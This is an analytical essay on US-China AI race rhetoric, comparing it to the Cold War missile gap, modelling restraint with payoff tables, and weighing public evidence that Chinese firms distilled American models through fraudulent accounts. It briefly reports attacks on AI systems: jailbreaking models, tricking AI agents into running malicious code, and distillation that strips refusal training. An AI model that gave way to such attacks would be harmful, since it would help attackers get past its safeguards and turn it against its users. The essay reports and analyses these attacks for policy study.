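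The note is about trade and investment, with batteries and electric vehicles as its main examples, and does not discuss AI. Its reasoning extends to AI only if commercial ties in AI would also give both countries something to lose. Such ties may have limited effect. Jervis argues that the gains from trade are rarely if ever enough to prevent war, and points out that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War. Werner claims only that economic ties would leave more room to manage security disputes, which is easier to defend.

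Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the Transformer article on lobbying, objects to the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and intends to use it for lasting dominance. People often call the prize a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for this prize a "dangerous fiction". According to Transformer, the fiction is dangerous because it distorts reality and could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

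A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains why someone might call the race with China a fiction. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds the danger that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the story is widely believed.

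The prediction that exaggerating the threat makes an arms race more likely is hard to test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh could take that as a sign of a self-fulfilling prophecy, while someone who had warned about China all along could take it as confirmation. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need evidence of why Chinese officials changed their minds, such as internal documents that mention American statements.

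In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and in 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects these statements but expresses doubt that a race to AGI has begun. A Chinese official who read them would be right to conclude that the United States intends to race. Some of the damage that critics blame on exaggeration may therefore come from stated American policy, and more careful language about China would not undo it.

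The argument that talk of an AI race can be self-fulfilling predates the current AI boom. In 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* warned that the rhetoric of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. It also accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in what companies and governments were doing.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes one way conflict might start. It draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The people who run the game came to worry that a state about to lose the race would launch a risky attack before its rival could deploy a transformative system. Players also tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Such games are good for finding ways a crisis could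 go wrong, but they are weak evidence about China because they record what the players imagine its leaders would do.

### The missile gap

Vagle (2026), a student at Stanford Law School, compared fear of China's AI to the Cold War missile gap in an October 2026 article for the law and policy site Just Security. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* argued that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they say that pacing American AI development would let China win.

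The missile gap was the belief, widespread in Washington from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. It grew after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American estimates of Soviet missile numbers climbed within months and then fell once satellites could photograph the launch sites.

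| When | Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence agencies | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | 100 possible in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| October 1959 | Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist | 1,500 by 1963 |
| January 1960 | US Air Force | More than 800 by 1963 |
| January 1960 | Allen Dulles, director of the CIA | 50 already in operation |
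| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies | No more than 25 |

Satellite photographs showed about 10 operational Soviet missiles, against 57 American ones. A later count puts the Soviet number at four. Senator John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and weeks after he became president his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that if there was a gap it was in America's favour. President Eisenhower had known from spy-plane photographs that the high estimates were wrong, but had not said so publicly in order to keep the flights secret.

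The episode supports the critics by showing that a false estimate can survive for years when politicians, journalists and a branch of the armed forces all find it useful. It also shows that exaggeration can waste money. In 1967 President Johnson said of the period before satellite photography, "We were building things we didn't need to build." But to support the claim about arms races, a historian would also have to show that the Soviet Union built more missiles because of the American alarm, which is much harder to establish than the miscount.

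A 1979 review found that American intelligence had also made the opposite mistake, underestimating how quickly Soviet missiles became more accurate in the 1970s. The Cold War record is a good reason to ask for evidence behind any estimate of Chinese AI, but it doesn't show whether today's estimates are too high. Estimates of AI are also easier to check in one respect. Americans couldn't test Soviet missiles themselves, but anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and measure what it does, although this doesn't show what a laboratory's unreleased models can do.

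### A two-country example

A simple game makes the critics' argument precise. Two countries each choose whether to hold back on AI or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. The trouble is that a country that holds back alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability, in one country's view, that the other will hold back. Its expected payoffs are then

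Holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. Suppose American leaders think there is a 0.75 chance that China will hold back. They expect 3 from holding back and 2.75 from racing, so they hold back. If exaggerated warnings lower their estimate to 0.6, they expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so they race. Chinese leaders who see this have reason to race too, and both countries end up with 2 instead of 4, even though nobody wanted an arms race and nobody had to lie.

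The warnings change the outcome only if they raise American leaders' estimate of the chance that China will race above the threshold. If the leaders had already put that chance at 0.5, they would have raced anyway. If the true chance was 0.6, the warnings corrected an underestimate. Trusting too much is also harmful, since a country that holds back against a rival certain to race gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing.

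The critics' argument fails if the payoff for racing alone is raised from 3 to 5, on the grounds that a country that gets far enough ahead could dictate terms to the other. Racing then brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible value of *p*. Even a country certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing. Exaggerating the threat can't change the decision, because it no longer depends on trust. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back.

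The dispute is therefore partly about which game the two countries are playing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's attack on the idea of decisive advantage matters here because, without such an advantage, the payoff for racing alone is probably nearer 3 than 5. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued in January 2026 that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind if American ones reached superintelligence, much as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argued that a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. That is reasonable for tanks and aircraft but less so for hacking, where a better model could be useful within days.

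Vagle's claim about Chinese capabilities affects a different number, the payoff for holding back alone. If China is far behind, the United States loses little by holding back while China races. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, the threshold for *p* falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it rises to 2, holding back alone is no worse than a race between both, and the United States should hold back if there is any chance that China will do the same. This version of the argument requires very little trust in Beijing, which makes it stronger than an appeal to good relations, but it depends on China staying behind during the pause.

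Werner's trade ties would affect the payoff for mutual restraint. If they raised it from 4 to 5, the threshold would again fall to 1/2. If they raised it to 6, trust would matter again even when racing alone is worth 5, because holding back would then be better whenever *p* was above 2/3.

### Whether a country can recover from falling behind

Thiessen (2026) rejects the Cold War comparison in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column from September. He argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building faster, but that the leader in AI keeps improving more quickly because better AI helps build the next AI. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who says that "if you've fallen behind, it's impossible for you to ever catch up."

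In the example's terms, Brose is saying that holding back alone is a catastrophe. If that payoff falls from 0 to −7, a country should hold back only when it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival will too. Jervis describes the same disagreement over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

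Brose's claim also affects whether the game is played once or many times. In a prisoner's dilemma that countries play only once, racing is the rational choice. If they play it every year, each can hold back until the other races, then race in response. With the payoffs above, a country that races first gains 1 in the first year (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later year (2 instead of 4). Holding back is the better choice as long as each country values the next year at more than a third of the present one and can tell when the other is racing. A permanent lead would end the game after the first move, so the other country could not respond later with punishment.

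The main evidence against a permanent lead in AI is that competitors have been able to copy the leaders' advances. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) describes Chinese developers using adversarial distillation to make gains at a speed that would otherwise be impossible. If copying is this easy, a country that falls behind can probably catch up. Anyone who accepts that American advances get copied but thinks a Chinese lead would be permanent needs to explain why Chinese laboratories would keep their secrets better. They might if they stopped publishing their models' weights.

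### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the idea that an agreement could secure the mutual restraint that the United States and China might both prefer. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, argues that China supports AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, so slowing everyone down would help it. Dodge and Hochberg say that American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side ignored it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

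Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign with no visible change in a country's inventory. Dodge and Hochberg recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent as broadly as possible while the United States develops AI as fast as it can.

In terms of the example, they put the chance that China would hold back at close to zero, and anyone who agrees should prefer racing. They base that estimate mostly on historical analogy. The Soviet and German cases show that governments cheat on arms agreements, but not how often, since the paper leaves out the agreements states have kept. The paper infers China's intentions from its trade behaviour and political system, without direct evidence of a plan to break an AI agreement.

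Their verification argument is stronger. They point to chip smuggling through Singapore and to Chinese customers renting restricted chips over the internet, and conclude that nobody could enforce a treaty. But this conflicts with their own proposal to enforce much stricter export controls on the same chips. If governments can learn to track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could use some of the same methods to check a limit on large data centres. A treaty would also require access inside China, which would be difficult, but China would have consented to it.

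Jervis argues that where governments can inspect each other, inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, though he accepts that even a perfect system could not guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful. He also suggests splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that a country loses little if the other side cheats on any one of them. For example, two governments might start by telling each other about serious AI accidents before they tried to limit training. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss such partial steps.

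In discussing distillation, Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek was "almost certainly trained using Western model outputs". If so, when American companies release better models faster, they also give Chinese developers better material to copy. Going as fast as possible would then widen the lead less than Dodge and Hochberg expect, unless American companies also made their models much harder to copy.

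### Whether better security makes restraint easier

The strongest objection to the critics is that some responses to a Chinese threat are defensive. Protecting model weights is the clearest example. Like Jervis's bars on the windows, better security at an American data centre does not give the United States any new way to attack China. It also passes Jervis's test for policy under uncertainty, which is that a policy should not fail disastrously if its assumptions are wrong. If China is trying to steal weights, the security is needed, and if it isn't, some money has been wasted. Perle's similar reasoning about weapons was wrong because weapons frighten people in a way that data-centre security mostly does not.

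Security may even be a condition for restraint. A country's leaders will be reluctant to pause if a rival can steal its best model, because the country could lose its whole lead overnight. Pausing is less risky if the model's weights are secure. In the example, suppose that good security raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1. The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so a country that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.6 would hold back instead of racing. If warnings about theft lead companies to protect their weights, they could make an arms race less likely, and a critic who dismisses them all as threat inflation would be working against restraint.

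Distillation complicates this, because it lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a discussion with staff from both companies, one speaker said that distillation keeps the copier behind the frontier, but warned that the copier's absolute capability also matters, since a model six to nine months behind the best may still be dangerous. Securing the weights would therefore protect the leader against the sudden loss of its most advanced model, but would do less to stop a rival from staying a short way behind.

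The critics could reply that security also makes racing more attractive, because a lead is worth more if nobody can steal it. Suppose that better security raises the payoff for holding back alone to 1 and the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 3.5. The threshold is then back at 2/3, so security has not helped restraint. If the payoff for racing alone rose above 4, racing would always be better. Jervis similarly argues that a state that becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than others still frightens them, because it can exploit them from safety. He illustrates how easily people overlook this with the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, but the Soviet Union did not see it that way.

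In reply, critics could support protecting model weights while opposing the measures that often accompany it, such as cutting China off from chips to stay permanently ahead. They could add that companies can improve their security without telling the public that China is about to dominate the world. This reply is reasonable, but critics who make it concede that some warnings about theft are useful. They would also still have to show that American leaders would use a secure lead to speed up.

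Werner comes close to the first half of this reply. He accepts "prudent national security safeguards" and wants the government to watch both American and Chinese companies closely, but he is writing about investment and does not mention model weights. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a newsletter essay from September, comes closer to the second half. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues and that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves, but he also asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. Neither writer proposes a policy that would both protect American models and reassure China about how the United States will use them.

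## What the critics say about theft, set against the evidence

The AI Now Institute and the Quincy Institute have written at length about the race with China, but neither appears to have published anything devoted to Chinese theft of model weights, theft by insiders or distillation. This is more certain for AI Now than for Quincy and its magazine, Responsible Statecraft. The omission makes their case incomplete, because in 2026 American companies and agencies began to make accusations that included names and numbers.

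The AI Now Institute lists 18 items of press coverage from early June to early August 2026, on subjects such as gig nursing, ride prices, data centres and European cloud computing. None is about Chinese copying, although Washington was discussing distillation that July in response to a new Chinese model. The institute does have technical staff. "Friendly Fire", which it published the same month, demonstrates that an attacker can trick AI agents searching for malicious code into running it.

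The institute's researchers came closest to the subject in October 2024, when Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) described "model extraction" in *Mind the Gap*. In model extraction, also called adversarial distillation, an adversary trains a model on another model's outputs to replicate its behaviour. The researchers say adversaries can already do this with ordinary access to a commercial model, and that such attacks make arguments about publishing model weights "futile" because hiding the weights does not stop the copying. Their main concern is military surveillance and targeting, and they suggest removing personal data from training sets and keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

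AI Now's own researchers therefore treated copying through outputs as a practical danger 16 months before the main accusations against Chinese companies, so the institute's allies cannot easily dismiss those accusations as rhetoric. But "futile" goes too far, because keeping weights secret still protects a great deal even if outputs leak. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a Senate hearing in April that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but that nobody can use it to steal a whole model (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Someone who copies the weights gets the model at once, without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it.

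### Sceptical arguments from outside the two institutes

Most of the sceptical case about theft comes from people outside the two institutes. The most careful version is *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj 2026), which Lawfare published in July. Sokhansanj accepts that Chinese companies have gone well beyond ordinary practice, but denies that distillation is theft and goes through the kinds of property a distiller might steal.

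Copyright covers a model's software code, but a distiller never sees it. Copyright does not cover the model's answers unless a human contributed enough to count as their author. Patents are a poor fit, and the leading labs have not claimed infringement. Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim about the mass scraping of life insurance quotes to proceed. But that case involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

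Toner leaves the trade secret question more open. She writes that if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, a court could see it as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Sokhansanj concedes that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but said in July that there was no evidence of this. In September three American agencies listed the extraction of "chain-of-thought" reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers, among the Chinese companies' methods. Models also show some reasoning to any customer, so the agencies' list does not establish whether the companies obtained the full hidden reasoning.

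That leaves a breach of the provider's terms of service and possibly a computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who enter parts of a system closed to them but not people who misuse access they have been given, so breaking the terms of service is not usually a crime. A company that returns under false names after the provider has cut it off may still be breaking the law. Sokhansanj wants the government to pursue the false accounts rather than turn model outputs into a new kind of property.

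Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" in *The distillation panic*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that it will taint a technique that universities and businesses need. He agrees that some Chinese labs hack American services or jailbreak them (trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and he wants this stopped. Plenty of evidence shows that distillation is common. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. Elon Musk admitted at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. Chinese models are distilled too. Semafor reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the firm CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek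 V4 Flash.

Others say that those making the theft accusations are hypocrites. When OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in January 2025, some people called it karma because they believed OpenAI had trained its models on data taken without permission, according to Princeton CITP's *It Wasn’t Me*. Food & Water Watch, which is closer to the restraint camp, makes a similar complaint about the industry. China's commerce ministry also alleges a "clear double standard", as quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

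Sceptics also point out that the companies supplying the evidence have their own interests. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic used its February disclosure to repeat its call for stronger export controls, which would hold back the companies it was accusing. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The companies had set up the forum to work on safety, and its public agenda did not include coordinating against Chinese competitors.

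Sokhansanj argues that nobody has shown how much distillation helps the leading Chinese models. It might advance them substantially, or it might mainly help smaller models and provide a way to check the leading models' results.

### Insiders

The best-proven theft was by an insider. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national employed at Google, copied large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the TPU chips Google designs for AI. His 2024 indictment involved two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty, making him the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Toner told the Senate of the verdict three months later but mentioned no sentence.

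A conviction is stronger evidence than anything published about distillation, and outsiders can read the court record. But it does not by itself show that Beijing ordered the theft. The Economic Espionage Act covers ordinary theft of trade secrets as well as economic espionage, and even economic espionage requires only that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit.

The damage is also hard to judge. Toner says that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, the great majority of which are run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Her list also includes what she calls algorithmic secrets, such as training recipes and new research ideas. Some of these fit into a single sentence, and researchers often take them to other companies when they change jobs. Customs checks and firewalls can't prevent this, and much of it is legal.

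A single conviction doesn't show how often insiders steal, and it doesn't justify suspecting Chinese employees in general, as critics accused the Justice Department's China Initiative of doing. Toner wants companies to have more legal freedom to vet and monitor people with access to sensitive secrets. But she asks for "a scalpel" and warns against anti-immigrant measures, because American AI depends heavily on foreign researchers.

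### Hackers and model weights

Hackers have also taken secrets from American AI companies, but Toner does not attribute either of her two examples to China. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times headline she cites says the breach raised fears "that China could, too". In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. A politician who calls these breaches Chinese theft needs further evidence.

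No theft on Toner's list involved the weights of a leading model, so the most serious accusation, that China has stolen such weights, has the least public evidence behind it. China could still have stolen some without the public knowing, since copying a file leaves the original in place and a company that discovers the copying has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Most of the government's public accusations in 2026 concerned distillation.

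Theft is still a real danger. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, which would be difficult but not impossible to steal. The Mercor hackers took about that much data from a supplier, which suggests that size alone is weak protection. Toner also cites a 2024 RAND study that found many ways leading AI companies could immediately improve their security.

### What the companies reported

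In January 2025, soon after the release of R1, OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of training on the answers of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" for this, according to Just Security. The three leading American developers gave more detail in February 2026.

OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls the conduct described in the memo theft. McIntyre's *China Stole OpenAI Secrets, Experts Say* (2026) quotes the memo's narrower wording from Reuters. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack involving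 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic published the most detailed account, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In June it made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among China's most widely used. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to Eric Schmidt's commission, collects the figures.

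| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Share of the total | Date of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 64% | June 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 29% | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 7% | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3% | February 2026 |

DeepSeek, the company politicians mention most, accounts for a tiny part of what Anthropic reported. MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the February figure. The four minimums total 45.35 million, slightly more than the 44.8 million in SCSP's headline. The study warns that these minimums cover different periods and that nobody has independently verified them.

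Outsiders would struggle to check Anthropic's claim about Alibaba because any single account would look normal. Anthropic attributes the activity to almost 25,000 accounts over the 45 days from April 22 to June 5. This works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. The case depends on how Anthropic linked the accounts to one another and to Alibaba, and on how it ruled out ordinary use.

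Some of the exchanges in Anthropic's count may come from people who only wanted help with their code, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and many people there want it. Traders run "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models and hide who sent them. Lawfare describes a commercial grey market that exists to serve paying Chinese customers, with the logs for distillation as "a happy by-product". Anthropic had reason to separate ordinary use from distillation, but it also had reason to report a large number.

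On the other hand, Anthropic had to admit that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its defences, which makes its disclosure more credible than a general warning about China. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, described similar conduct, although all three companies gain if the government treats distillation as a threat.

### What the government added

In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) quotes the memorandum as saying that the government "has information indicating" this. If that information came from the American companies, the memorandum added little to what they had already said. Kratsios also called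 legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models, so his office did not treat the technique itself as theft.

TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies two months earlier. The cable may only repeat Anthropic's report, in which case it adds no evidence, as in the earlier probability example.

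In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks, according to DW. Washington responded with concerns about distillation, and in September the agencies accused Moonshot of extracting "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 went on general release on June 9, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Export controls took it off the market from June 12 to July 1, and K3 was out by July 23, so Moonshot had less than four weeks of open access. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but probably not to supply most of its training. A company can also switch quickly when a better source appears. SCSP repeats a report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

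The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the country's signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies, published the most important government document, a joint advisory, on September 8. It accuses six companies, the three in the cable plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The advisory says which American models each company used and what for. It describes bulk subscriptions that teams of developers shared, and systems for detecting whether an American provider had tampered with its answers. An American company could not easily learn all of this from its own logs, so the agencies probably had other sources, which makes the advisory better evidence than the cable.

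Some of its details are inconsistent, however. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain why the list includes products newer than the original R1, but not products newer than mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These mistakes do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the specifics.

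The next day, China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, which is true but does not answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts.

### Evidence from China

Some evidence does not depend on American companies or spies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes how a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences jailbroke several Chinese models and scored how readily each indicated a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These researchers had no obvious reason to help Washington, and others can repeat the test. But a model can also learn such answers from chatbot conversations posted online, so the test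 raises suspicion but does not prove a covert campaign.

In August, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that studies China's military, reviewed Chinese research on military applications. They found that researchers had used the outputs of American models to build military systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is the strongest public evidence that distillation serves the Chinese armed forces, because it comes from the researchers' own papers.

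| Evidence | Who collected it | What outsiders can check | What it shows about the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's conviction | Federal prosecutors | The court record | No proof of state orders |
| Reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | The companies, from their own systems | Very little | Company conduct |
| White House memorandum and State Department cable | Unclear, possibly the companies | Very little | Company conduct |
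| NSA, CISA and FBI | The agencies, from undisclosed sources | Names and dates of models | The government probably knew |
| SCSP | Its staff, mostly from others' reports | The sources it cites | State bodies use DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences test | Chinese academics | The test, by repeating it | Nothing |
| Reuters and Jamestown Foundation | Journalists and analysts, from Chinese papers | The papers | Military research used American outputs |

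None of this shows that Beijing directs the companies' campaigns. The agencies wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can tolerate a practice without organising it, and the companies have ample commercial reason to distil on their own. In April Toner told senators that it was an open question whether the companies were coordinating, with or without the government's help, and asked American intelligence agencies to find out.

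SCSP finds documented government use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect government ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Alibaba and MiniMax account for more than nine-tenths of the distillation exchanges that Anthropic reported, so Alibaba is the only one of the four with clear evidence of both heavy distillation and state use.

### The case for alarm

CNAS (2026) makes the more careful case that distillation threatens national security. It accepts that the technique has legitimate uses but calls covert distillation a "strategic vulnerability". It reports that the People's Liberation Army's Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. It worries most that Chinese models will acquire the hacking ability of the best American ones and help groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has already broken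 into American networks.

Anthropic also argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that a distiller can copy an American model's abilities without copying the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The company warns that the danger grows if the distiller then publishes the weights, because no government can control where they go.

This argument depends on dangerous abilities transferring through distillation, regardless of whether distillation is theft or the Chinese government ordered it. One test in July suggests that they do not always transfer. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's hacking ability was significantly below that of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3 rivalled Fable 5 on several general benchmarks and, if the agencies are right, learned from it. A distiller can copy only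 what it gets the original model to reveal, so Fable 5's refusals may have kept its hacking ability from being copied. However, K3 is only one model, and a later one could do better.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, goes much further. It refers to "illegal distillation" and says that Chinese developers cannot train leading models independently. Calling distillation illegal presupposes an answer to a legal question that Sokhansanj and Toner treat more carefully. The claim about Chinese developers conflicts with Toner's judgement that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation. She warns that policy would go wrong if it assumed Chinese advances rest solely on theft. American policymakers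 who believed that might expect Chinese AI to stall once American companies had closed the false accounts.

People who call for alarm also disagree about what distillation implies for export controls. Anthropic says distillation undermines the controls because it lets Chinese labs close a gap that the controls are supposed to preserve. Chan presents it as one way for Chinese labs to cope with a shortage of chips. A restraint advocate could conclude that the controls helped to cause the behaviour that Washington now cites as a reason for more controls, much as Liu and Widder describe with DeepSeek's H800 chips. But IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a think tank that wants government action, repeats Anthropic's point that large-scale distillation takes a great deal of computing power, so scarce chips limit it too. The controls probably give Chinese companies more reason to distil and less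 capacity to do it. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect is larger.

### Which sceptical arguments survive

Sokhansanj's version of the argument that distillation isn't theft holds up. The developer still has the original model, no court appears to have found that a model's answers are property, and the strongest legal complaint is about false accounts. The Chinese commerce ministry's version fails because the fact that a technique is common does not excuse deceiving a company that has refused access. Musk's testimony shows that American companies distil one another's models, but not that any of them used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do so.

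The accusation of hypocrisy is a useful argument against giving AI companies a property right in their models' answers, though it does not show that the Chinese companies behaved properly. In 2025 OpenAI asked the government to let it train on other people's copyrighted work. If Congress allowed that and also created the property right, AI companies could train on everyone's work while stopping others from training on their models' answers. Sokhansanj reasonably objects that this would concentrate power in a few firms, which is also AI Now's main concern. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. Critics could oppose new property rights and still support action against the people who run the false accounts.

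The argument about interested firms has weakened since February. It still applies to the exchange counts, which come from Anthropic alone, and to every later document that repeats them. It does not explain the Chinese academics' test or the military papers, and it only partly explains the agencies' advisory. Someone who rejected all the evidence because Anthropic wants export controls would have to assume that competitors, intelligence agencies and Chinese researchers had separately made similar mistakes.

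Of the critics' claims about theft, their doubt about how much Chinese models gain from distillation holds up best against the evidence. The agencies say that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate" that distillation is the core of the companies' development. But scale is evidence of effort, and the benefit may have been modest. SCSP, which favours a strong response, concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate gains due to China's own engineering from gains due to distillation. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling distillation only "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress.

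The number of exchanges cannot show how much distillation helped Chinese developers. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of useful text, an invented figure, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted would yield 16 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of a training set of several trillion. But developers often use distilled answers late in training, to teach a model how to reason or write code, when a small amount of good material can matter a lot. Sokhansanj's best example is also inconclusive. DeepSeek built one of China's strongest models with only 150,000 reported exchanges, which suggests that it did not need much distillation. But Anthropic can count only the traffic to Claude, and the agencies say that DeepSeek also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

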